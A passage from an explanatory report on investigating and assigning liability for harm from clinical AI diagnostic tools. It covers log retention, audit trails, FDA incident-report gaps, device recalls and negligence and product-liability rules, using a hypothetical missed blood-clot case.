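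Patients usually have much longer to bring a claim than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. Germany's civil code generally allows three years from the end of the year in which the patient learns of the injury and who was responsible, with an outer limit of 30 years for injuries to health. If a German hospital sends the patient in the clot case home on 10 March 2029 and the patient learns the facts that spring, the claim can start as late as 31 December 2032. If the hospital kept its logs for only six months, it could have deleted them in September 2029. In England, the Limitation Act 1980 allows three years from the injury or from the date the patient knew of it, and for a child the three years start at 18.

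The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a court or regulator could decide that the appropriate period for a diagnostic model is as long as patients can sue. Courts may also count missing logs against the party that should have kept them. A German hospital could act before any such ruling by copying the seven items into the patient's treatment record. Doctors must already keep that record for ten years after the treatment ends, so the hospital would have the items for most claims.

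### New designs

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a dated sequence of entries that people can add to but cannot alter without detection. Such trails commonly store with each entry a short code computed from the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the match with the next. The trail covers a language model from its training data to its use, and records human decisions alongside technical events. In the clot case, it would include the committee's approval of 0.02 and any warning the committee had chosen to accept. Ojewale and colleagues have published software that adds such a trail to common development tools with modest overhead. They show that it works as a prototype but have not tried it in a hospital investigation.

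Bao and colleagues changed the AI system itself. Their system, Decision2Care, asks a model a series of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions instead of writing out its reasoning. The model returns a probability for every possible answer, and a separate program then applies fixed rules, such as ordering a test if its probability is at least 0.5. Decision2Care logs each question, the patient information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule, so a reviewer can ask any question again from the same starting point.

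One of the 546 patients had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave a probability of 0.05 for a clot in the lung and 0.89 for an inflamed gallbladder, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after one of the chest. If a patient like this were harmed while waiting for the chest scan, reviewers could see the probabilities at every step.

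Bao and colleagues could also remove a result, repeat the diagnosis and see what changed. Without two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes, accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. The researchers traced each of the four confident but wrong diagnoses to a single imaging report. This is stronger evidence than a written explanation, which may leave out whatever drove the answer.

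Decision2Care was right in 86.5 per cent of cases on average, compared with 91.7 per cent for the best language-model system in the study. Its results also varied somewhat between runs, with 13 or 14 of the 15 lung clots diagnosed correctly. Bao and colleagues tested it on old records, so no clinician saw its output. The design makes it easier to find out why a model gave a score, but a hospital would still have to record separately what the clinician did with that score.

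Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, developed ClinTraj, a method for checking an AI system's decisions throughout a patient's stay. They rebuilt 300 cases as sequences of decision points and gave the system only the evidence available at each point. When they couldn't tell when a result became known, they released it on the latest plausible day. Another language model rated each decision for possible harm, and clinicians rated a sample to correct the model's figures.

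Among the hospital cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2 per cent had passed through at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. In two other sets of cases, the figures were 76.2 and 39.6 per cent. The AI treated no patients, so these are judgements about what could have happened if staff had followed it. The language model and the clinicians also disagreed more about harm than about anything else they rated. Still, the result is a good reason to log every step, because a record of the final diagnosis alone would have left out most of these decisions.

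Chen and colleagues also went back to the first error in a case and told the system what was wrong, what it should do and why. This fixed 73.6 per cent of 150 errors, compared with 24.8 per cent when they only rejected the decision and asked it to reconsider. But in 30.2 per cent of the corrected cases, the system then did something else that was potentially unsafe. A log entry showing that a clinician corrected the AI would therefore not prove that its later advice was safe.

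The method's rules against hindsight would suit any trace. Reviewers know the final diagnosis, but they must judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, so they cannot penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support. They must also accept any defensible alternative, and may call a decision harmful only if it had a credible consequence for that patient. In the clot case, reviewers could not blame the clinician for failing to act on a positive D-dimer before it arrived at 20:31. They also could not find out what an ultrasound would have shown, because a replayed case has no results for tests that nobody performed.

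### Objections to keeping more

Cost is the most common complaint about rules like these. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem. Storage is a small part of the cost of keeping logs. A model that scores 500 patients every 15 minutes produces 17.5 million scores a year, which take up about 35 gigabytes at two kilobytes each. Connecting the laboratory, the records system and the model costs far more, as does keeping old versions in working order. Small hospitals could struggle to pay for this separately, but a developer could build most of it once for all its customers.

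Detailed logs also create another copy of sensitive health data, which someone could steal or misuse. The hospital can reduce the risk by storing the logged items in the patient's record, which it has to protect anyway, and by limiting who can search them. Deleting the inputs early would protect the patient's privacy but could destroy the only proof that the score was wrong, and most patients would probably rather have that proof.

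Staff worry that managers could rank doctors using logs that show how long a doctor looked at a score, or how often a doctor overruled one. A doctor who expects to be questioned about every scan ordered below the threshold may stop ordering them, and the hospital would lose much of the benefit of having a clinician check the model. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it does not cover what managers may do with the logs. Hospitals could leave out viewing times and use clinicians' entries only for safety reviews, but they could not promise complete confidentiality, because a court might order disclosure.

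Finally, a log can record everything that happened on the screen without showing why it happened. The entries for the clot case show that the clinician saw the score of 1.2 per cent at 20:06 and agreed with it at 20:14. In between, the clinician may have examined the leg again or been with another patient. Johnston and colleagues reply, with good reason, that investigators have always combined records with interviews. A clinician who is asked on day six "what did you do after the score came up at 20:06?" will probably remember more than one who is asked only what happened that evening.

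## What reported incidents reveal about causes

An investigator who has reconstructed the clot case from one hospital's logs would also want to know whether the same model has failed elsewhere. In the United States, the main place to look is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, the FDA's public collection of reports of problems with medical devices. The reports show many different ways medical AI can go wrong, but few establish what caused a particular injury.

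### How MAUDE works

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as Babic and colleagues explain. Manufacturers must also report a harmless malfunction if it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if the danger to the public calls for urgent action. Clinicians, patients and carers may report voluntarily. Each report includes a label (malfunction, injury or death), codes for the type of problem and a written account.

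The reporting rules date from 1995, and the system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. If an implant breaks, a surgeon can remove it and an engineer can examine it. But an engineer can investigate a score of 0.012 only if somebody saved the inputs and the model version.

The clot case might never reach the database. A single missed clot is not necessarily a malfunction, and some decision-support software is exempt from FDA regulation, so nobody would have to report its failures. If the hospital reported the case anyway, the most fitting code would probably be "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". According to openFDA, the agency's public data service, 250,506 reports received between June and October 2026 carry that code, more than any other. Another 17,327 carry "Insufficient Device Problem Information", and none of the 40 most common codes refers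 to AI. A second hospital with the same fault would struggle to find the first report unless it searched by the product's name, and it would then depend on what the written account included.

### What researchers found in the reports

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an early analysis of 266 reports, from 2015 to October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. Problems with acquiring data contributed to 82 per cent of the events, and problems inside the device, mostly algorithm errors, to 11 per cent. These figures are weak evidence that bad input is the main danger, because 184 of the reports concerned one model of mammography machine, and most of those described mechanical failures, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. Only 15 reports described a device that had captured faulty data, the closest match to the fault in the clot case, compared with 25 that described algorithm errors.

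Mistakes in using a device contributed to 18 events, and 10 of these hurt a patient, compared with 33 of the other 248. Such mistakes may be more dangerous than faults in the device, but the difference could also come partly from how events are reported. Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports. They have to report many faults whether or not anyone gets hurt, but they may hear of a user's mistake only when someone is hurt.

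Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports in 2024 and judged 108 of them potentially related to AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell. AI could therefore have played a part in as many as 60 per cent of the events, or in fewer than 25 per cent if some of the 108 did not involve it.

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and found that none gave the location of the event and 32 per cent lacked its date. They also found that 73 per cent omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, although their counts (610 of 943) come to 65 per cent. For medical devices in general, the figure was 43 per cent. The missing locations are a particular problem for AI, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

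Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that people use at home. Neither produces a score like the one in the clot case. Many of the glucose reports attribute the problem to user error. In one, the user had used an expired cartridge of test strips. The only two reports labelled "death" also concerned the glucose monitor, but their written accounts describe both deaths as unrelated to it. Counting labels without reading the accounts would therefore give a misleading number of deaths involving AI devices.

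Even the number of reports varies between studies. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE in November 2024 and found 489 reports for 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. That is about half the total Babic and colleagues found for a largely overlapping list of devices. Lin and colleagues probably missed some reports because they matched them to devices by the FDA's clearance and approval numbers, which many reports lack.

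A newer count, in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI. At least 115 of them (8 per cent) mention software, algorithms or programming. That share is a poor guide to how often AI was at fault, because a nurse who reports a wrong reading may not know that an algorithm produced it, and a report of a software problem may concern a frozen screen rather than the AI's output.

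### What recalls add

Recall notices give a reason more often than incident reports do. Lin and colleagues found that 40 of their 691 devices had been recalled, 113 times in total, with 75 per cent of the recalls for software issues. Some of the reasons correspond to steps between a patient's data and the outcome. One product could bring up a different patient when a clinician compared scans, another displayed the wrong reference ranges, and a third had such low sensitivity that it delayed diagnosis and treatment.

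*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them (4.8 per cent), typically about 15 months after authorisation. They recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 per cent of software-only products, so many recalls may have little to do with a model's predictions.

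Ren and colleagues also looked at which kinds of problem report were associated with a recall. Devices with reports of usage problems had about 3.3 times the recall risk of devices without them, after adjustment for other features (plausible range 0.97 to 10.7). For devices with reports marked "insufficient information", the figure was about 3.1 (0.90 to 12.9). Both findings are weak because the ranges include 1, which would mean no difference.

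Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice in the 18 European countries that the study covered. In Lin and colleagues' data, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no report in MAUDE. Some manufacturers may have found the fault before it affected anyone. Others may have had incidents that nobody reported, or that the researchers failed to match. The absence of MAUDE reports is therefore little evidence that a model is safe.

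### How far individual cases got

A complete trace would establish that the output was wrong, that it changed the patient's care, and that this change caused the harm. In every case in the table, at least one of these is not established. Reuters described the cases involving heart monitors and fetal scans, and the other three are among the 266 early reports.

| Case | Was the output wrong? | Did it change care? | Did that harm the patient? |
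|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen reports that Medtronic heart monitors missed abnormal rhythms or pauses | In one case, by the company's own review | Not stated | Medtronic says no patient came to harm |
| Heart software gave flow values of 0.83 and 0.92, both above the 0.80 cut-off | Yes: a second analysis gave less than 0.50 and 0.74 | Not stated | Not stated |
| A home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm to five people having heart attacks | Perhaps not: the rhythm can stay normal during a heart attack | One user put off seeking help because of it | The user thought so, but nobody confirmed it |
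| An ultrasound scan missed a leaking heart valve | Yes, after a user had replaced the manufacturer's settings | Treatment came late | The patient died; the effect of the delay is unknown |
| Software for scans in pregnancy allegedly mislabelled parts of the fetus | Disputed: its owner, Samsung Medison, sees no safety issue in the report | Not stated | The report mentions no harm |

The home heart monitor case is the most instructive of these. The manufacturer attributed the events to user error because the instructions warn that the device cannot detect a heart attack. That may be correct, but the patient who waited had still relied on the device. The patient's account, though written after the event, gives the reason for waiting, which is better evidence of reliance than most reports contain. A database search for faulty devices would miss this case.

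The Medtronic reports show how much outsiders depend on the company's account of what went wrong. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents, and told Reuters that some came from problems with displaying data rather than from the AI. It would not fully explain each one. Medtronic may well be right about all 16, but outsiders cannot check. They also cannot check HeartFlow's finding that an analyst made the mistake in its 2019 case.

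Babic and colleagues want serious injuries and deaths to be independently investigated before anyone files a report. This would help a great deal, but it would require staff. Reuters reported that an FDA unit specialising in AI lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025. The US health department responded that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

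### The TruDi dispute

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It does not give a diagnostic score, but the dispute over it is relevant because it concerns whether a rise in reports can show that AI caused harm.

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. According to Reuters, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. Both sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed.

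Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection. Both lawsuits were still under way when Reuters published its article.

Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. Suppose surgeons had performed the same number of operations each year and reported the same share of problems. By the formula for the probability of necessity, at least 89 per cent of the later events would then not have happened without some change in the system or in how surgeons used it. But if the number of operations and the share of problems reported had both tripled, those changes alone would explain the ninefold rise. Reuters gives no figures for the number of operations,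 so we cannot tell from the reports alone which explanation is right.

Even good figures would not settle either lawsuit. A real rise could come from something else in the update, and it would not show what caused a particular patient's stroke. To determine that, investigators would need to compare the position on the surgeon's screen with the instrument's actual position, then ask what the surgeon would have done with a correct display. A lawyer for one patient told a judge that, by the surgeon's own records, the surgeon had no idea the instruments were near the carotid artery. That could be because the screen showed a false position or because the surgeon misread a correct one. A court order kept the records from Reuters.

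### New places to report

ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, extended its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network is free and confidential, and it accepts reports of errors that somebody caught before they reached a patient. ECRI promises that its clinicians and engineers will investigate every submission and tell the sender what they found. That would be much more than MAUDE offers the hospital in the clot case. But as a private body, ECRI cannot force a developer to hand over a model's version history.

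England's national service for recording safety incidents, Learn from Patient Safety Events, apparently has no category for AI. Clive Flashman of the organisation Patient Safety Learning said that the service files AI incidents under "IT issues", along with broken laptops and failed servers, according to *AI and Patient Safety*, the software company RLDatix's summary of a 2026 discussion. He also said that many people do not know they can report AI incidents to the MHRA, the UK's device regulator, which has received far fewer reports than its counterparts abroad. If that is right, anyone looking for cases like the missed clot would have to read through many reports of ordinary computer faults.

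Other countries have similar gaps. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, compared 20 regulators' databases as of May 2025. Most did not mark which devices use AI. The FDA keeps a separate list, but Ong and colleagues doubted that every device on it belonged there. They put considerable effort and expertise into searching several databases for harm from AI devices, but got only "a hazy view".

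Regulators may change what they collect. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked, among other things, how to monitor them once they are in use.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate of harm

Most people want to know what proportion of patients AI harms when clinicians use it. Nobody has a reliable count of the patients harmed or of the patients for whom clinicians used AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin found no published estimate of AI-related harm based on a count of uses.

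The number of harmed patients is hard to estimate because reports leave out many harms and include others that AI did not cause. Suppose MAUDE receives 100 reports of injuries involving AI devices in a year. If AI caused between 25 and 60 per cent of them, and people report between 1 and 10 per cent of all AI-caused injuries, then AI caused between 250 and 6,000 injuries that year. These percentages are illustrative. Narrowing the ranges would require properly investigating many cases and searching for injuries that nobody reported.

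Some failures are especially unlikely to be reported. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors in a triage unit who find a tool useless and ignore it. They would see no malfunction to report, so the regulator would never learn of the problem. Errors can also go unnoticed when software works without a clinician. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that clear some X-rays without a radiologist, so the usual second look at a radiologist's work no longer happens. The paper therefore suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images the software has called normal.

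The number of uses is missing simply because MAUDE does not collect it. A product with 300 reports may be safer than one with three if clinicians use it a thousand times as often. The number of products is also growing, so reports would probably increase even if every device stayed as safe as before. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024, and *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the total at about 1,600 in September 2026.

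ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for safety, quality or compliance, about the past year. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. This shows that such errors happen but not how often, because each respondent may oversee anywhere from a handful of AI outputs to several million. A further 35 per cent did not know whether they had come across a wrong output.

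Clinical trials can give a true rate, because researchers count every patient and compare those whose clinicians had the tool with those whose clinicians did not. But few developers have run them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Just three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission.

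Better reports would probably help investigators find causes long before anyone could calculate a rate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want each report to name the product and version, and to describe the state of the inputs, the output, the user's response and what happened next. A hospital that had kept the minimum record for the clot case could supply nearly all of this. It would report that the software had stored a pending D-dimer as negative, and any other hospital with the same product could then search its logs for that fault.

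## Who should bear the loss when the cause cannot be established?

Reporting the D-dimer fault could protect patients in other hospitals, but it would not pay for the care or lost earnings of the patient in the clot case. The patient usually has to sue for those, and a court must decide the claim even if half the evidence is missing. A patient who cannot prove enough bears the loss. Doctors, lawyers and legislators disagree about whether that is fair when a diagnostic model was involved, and about who should pay instead.

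### What a negligence claimant must prove

Most lawsuits over a missed diagnosis allege negligence. The patient must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care (breach) and that this failure caused the injury. In England, as Berz explains, the patient must prove both on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that each is more likely than not.

Breach and causation require different parts of the trace. Breach depends on what data the model received, what the screen showed, which threshold applied and how the clinician responded. Causation depends on whether proper care would have led to an ultrasound, whether the scan would have found a clot, and whether treatment would have stopped the clot from reaching the lung. Proof that the score was wrong establishes neither, because a clinician can act reasonably on a wrong score.

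English courts judge a doctor's conduct by two tests, each named after a case. Under the Bolam test, from 1957, doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The patient in that case was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs, and lost because doctors at the time differed over whether to use them. The Bolitho test, from 1997, adds that the accepted practice must have a logical basis.

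A clinician who followed the hospital's threshold of 0.02 would have a good defence under Bolam if other responsible doctors use a similar one. The patient could use Bolitho to attack the threshold. Berz cites Marriott, a 1999 case, as an example of courts finding it illogical not to refer a patient when the risk was small but the possible harm serious. At a score of 1.2 per cent, a scan is worth doing only if finding one clot justifies at least 82 needless scans (0.988 / 0.012). The hospital's threshold sets that number at 49, and a judge would have to decide whether that is defensible. The threshold would be much easier to defend if the committee had written down its reasons.

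American law is broadly similar. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) describes US medical malpractice as a separate category of tort in which a doctor is liable for failing to use reasonable care if that failure caused the injury. Expert witnesses usually tell the jury what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. Many states also cap damages.

Many claims that establish a breach of duty fail because the patient cannot prove that the breach caused the harm. In the English case of Wilsher (1988), a premature baby lost most of their sight after doctors gave too much oxygen, one of five possible causes. The House of Lords held that the child had to prove that the oxygen was responsible.

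Suppose experts in the clot case estimate a 60 per cent chance that an ultrasound would have found the clot, and an 80 per cent chance that treatment would then have protected the lung. Multiplying these gives a 48 per cent chance that scanning would have protected the lung, so the patient narrowly loses. But English courts generally treat a past fact as certain once it is more likely than not. A judge who first found that the scan would have shown the clot, and only then considered treatment, might decide for the patient on the same evidence.

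Some legal systems avoid this all-or-nothing result by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. Wei and colleagues list France, Italy and many US states among them. The patient might recover 48 per cent of the damages there. English courts have refused to do this in medical cases. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a late diagnosis had cut a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42 to 25 per cent. The claim failed because the chance was already below half before the delay.

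### The clinician as the person who decides

The simplest rule is that whoever makes the decision is responsible for it. Under NHS England's guidance, a health professional must take the final decision when AI supports care. A panellist quoted by Medical Economics told physicians that they "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The clinician in the clot case examined the leg, and could have asked about the D-dimer and ordered a scan whatever the score. A clinician who expects to be held responsible for a decision also has a reason to check it.

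The rule is also practical for patients. They know who treated them, and they don't have to work out which company wrote which piece of software. If the clinician is an employee, the hospital is normally liable for the clinician's negligence, so someone can usually pay.

Developers can use contracts to assign responsibility to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

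Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that this is unfair. They liken the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine, because a clinician can absorb liability for errors made elsewhere. They also compare the clinician to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything. The clinician in the clot case had more time, but the screen showed no sign that anything was wrong.

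Lawton and colleagues think patients will sue clinicians even when the software is at fault, because a negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence than a claim against a developer. The hospital may pay the damages, but only after a court has found the doctor at fault. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared a personal interest because he could be held liable in this way himself.

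The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of wrongdoing, warned ministers in June 2026 that courts could hold a doctor wholly liable after an AI tool misses a lung tumour on an X-ray (The Guardian, 2026).

The warning may overstate the danger in a case like this one. Berz thinks a clinician who relies on a properly endorsed tool, such as one NICE recommends, has at first sight acted reasonably. The clinician in the clot case followed the hospital's rule and saw no warning, so a claim against them would probably fail. It would be much stronger if the clinician knew the D-dimer was still pending. But if that claim fails, the patient must bring a harder one against the hospital or the developer.

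### Treating the model as a product

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. Wei and colleagues give the usual justification that those who profit from selling a product should also bear the cost of the harm it does. A developer can spread that cost across all its customers and can correct the fault.

The Medical Protection Society wants AI tools to count as products under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026). The health department said it would review the proposal. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is drafting guidelines on liability for AI.

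The Act currently fits software poorly. Lawton and colleagues point out that it apparently does not cover software supplied without hardware. It also judges a product as it was when supplied, so it may not cover a fault introduced by a later update. A producer has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A doctor who loses a negligence case can seek a contribution from the developer, but must show that the developer was also liable to the patient, and the contract may rule out any contribution.

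Even if the definition of a product changed, courts would still have to decide when a probability is defective. Wei and colleagues note that under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A developer could therefore argue that a model that misses a tumour performs badly but is not unsafe, though this argument is weak when doctors use the output to decide who gets treatment. The developer has a stronger argument when the score is well calibrated, because nobody is entitled to expect that all 1,000 patients scored at 1.2 per cent will be free of clots. The D-dimer error is a far clearer defect, since any user would expect software not to treat a pending test as negative.

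### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

European product liability law has helped few victims so far. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found only 547 court cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. One common explanation is the cost of litigation, which rises with the product's complexity.

The EU has rewritten its product liability law in Directive 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers software, including AI systems, however the developer supplies it. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after sale if it still controls the product through updates. These changes remove two of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues found in the British Act, but the defence based on scientific knowledge generally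 remains.

The patient begins by presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these applies:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
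- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typical of that defect. If proving the case is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, the patient has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

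The Directive could greatly help a patient like the one in the clot case. The conflict between the low score and the positive D-dimer in the chart should make the claim plausible enough for a disclosure order. A clot in the lung is also the kind of harm one would expect from a falsely low clot score, so the court might presume causation. The developer could rebut that presumption with evidence that the clot formed after the visit.

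Many patients will not benefit from the Directive for years, because it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A model sold in 2025 generally stays under the old rules. If a country is late in passing its own law, a patient there usually cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. The Directive does not apply in England, and it covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not hospitals that only use a product.

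A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission has withdrawn it. It might not have helped in the clot case anyway. Berz criticises it for assuming that cases where a clinician acts on an AI's advice pose no special legal difficulty.

### Responsibility according to control

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants each party to be responsible for what it controls. Its framework, released in late October 2026, assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to protect patients from faults they cannot control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*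 (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which let a company pass its losses on to a customer.

In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. It wants hospitals and others that require doctors to use a product to be held responsible for its harmful errors. In one of the AMA's examples, which is similar to the clot case, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to check the inputs.

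This approach puts the loss on whoever can prevent the next error. The hospital's IT staff and the software supplier can repair an input feed, but nobody at the bedside can. That argument is a good one regardless of who makes it, though all the parties have interests at stake. The AMA has an interest in moving liability away from doctors, hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, and AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes extra monitoring that ignores a product's actual risk.

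Its weakness is that a court has to know which link failed before it can ask who controlled it. Suppose the log in the clot case is missing, and experts think there is a 40 per cent chance that the records supplier's software caused the wrong score, a 35 per cent chance that the developer's did, and a 25 per cent chance that hospital staff mistyped an entry. Under the ordinary rule the patient loses against all three, because no one of them is more likely than not to have been responsible, even though one of them was.

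Proportionate liability would divide the damages according to the probability that each party caused the harm. If the loss were £500,000, the supplier would pay £200,000, the developer £175,000 and the hospital £125,000. Two of them would be paying for harm they had not caused, although over many such cases each would pay roughly its fair share if the percentages were about right. The best source for those percentages would be logs from other patients. Berz thinks such schemes may deserve consideration where opacity routinely makes it impracticable to identify who was responsible, but expects they would need legislation.

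It might be fairer to the patient if the hospital paid the whole sum and then sought contributions from the others. The patient always knows which hospital treated them. The hospital chose both suppliers, and it could have insisted on logs and refused an indemnification clause. A small hospital might have little bargaining power, so it would need insurance. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for clinicians and developers to share such risks through an insurance pool, which could be extended to hospitals.

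### When a party has not kept the records

Courts can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have counted against whoever caused it to be missing. An early example is Armory v Delamirie (1722), in which a jeweller refused to return the stones from a ring that a chimney sweep's boy had found. The court told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the jeweller produced them.

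Berz uses two modern cases to show how far the principle extends. In Keefe (2010), an employer had failed to take legally required noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. In Shawe-Lincoln (2012), nobody had a duty to keep the missing call log, so the court declined to draw the inference the claimant wanted. Berz concludes that an inference may depend on whether the evidence is missing because someone breached a duty, and whether that duty was meant to protect that kind of information.

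By that standard, a hospital would be in serious trouble if it deleted the log after the family complained, but much safer if it had never recorded the model's inputs, at least until a law or professional standard clearly requires it to. Legal duties to keep such logs are still limited. Berz argues that a party who uses a black box nevertheless "may not be permitted to hide inside it", because courts may adjust what they expect from a patient when the use of AI has created the gap in the evidence.

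It seems right to hold a missing log against the hospital, but only on facts the log would have contained. If the hospital destroyed the record of the model's inputs, a court could fairly assume that it showed the D-dimer as negative. The log would not have shown whether an ultrasound would have found the clot, so its loss should not help the patient on that point. The patient also cannot simply argue that the missed clot is itself evidence of carelessness. Courts sometimes allow that argument for accidents that do not normally happen without carelessness, but even a sound model misses some clots.

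### The clot case under each rule

The table compares the likely results when the patient can prove the D-dimer error and when the log is missing.

| Rule | D-dimer error proved | Log missing |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim against the clinician | Probably fails, because the clinician followed the rule and saw no warning | Probably fails for the same reason |
| Negligence claim against the hospital | May succeed if the hospital should have tested how the feed handled pending results | Probably fails unless the court draws an adverse inference |
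| Product claim in England | Uncertain, because the software may not count as a product | Fails, because the patient cannot show which product was defective |
| Claim under the revised EU Directive | Likely to succeed against the maker of the faulty software, if it is new enough | May succeed if a defendant withholds evidence or a defect is likely |
| Responsibility according to control | Whoever controlled the faulty feed pays | Gives no answer |
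| Proportionate liability | The party at fault pays everything | Each possible party pays a share |

In nearly every row, the patient must also show that a scan would have prevented the lung clot. The main exception is the Directive, which contains a presumption of causation.

None of these rules is likely to compensate a patient who had a correct score of 1.2 per cent under a sensible threshold, because nobody made a mistake. Berz mentions no-fault compensation as another possible response. It would not require proof that anyone was careless, but it would normally still require a finding that the care caused the injury. New Zealand and Sweden, which compensate many medical injuries without proof of fault, both require this causal link.

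A fund could also show what a threshold costs. To use invented figures, suppose that of every 1,000 patients scored 1.2 per cent, 12 have a missed clot, and 2 of those 12 suffer a serious lung clot and need £100,000 each. The fund would have to collect £200 for every patient with that score. If a scan cost less than £200, the hospital would save money by scanning them all.

### How people assign blame

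Experiments suggest that disagreeing with AI can hurt a doctor in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a study in *NEJM AI* led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. Mock jurors considered two simulated lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a CT scan. One patient had a brain bleed and suffered irreversible damage, and the other died of lung cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had agreed with the radiologist or flagged the problem.

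When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9 per cent of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7 per cent in the second. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. The figures do not measure the effect of the AI alone, because some jurors would have sided with the patient anyway. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate.

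The last result matters for a tool like the leg-clot model because most of the patients it flags have no clot. A jury that did not know this might think any doctor who ignored an alert was reckless. The study is most relevant to the United States, since judges in England decide negligence claims against doctors without a jury. It also suggests that the clinician in the clot case would be in a better position than the radiologists, because the clinician and the model agreed.

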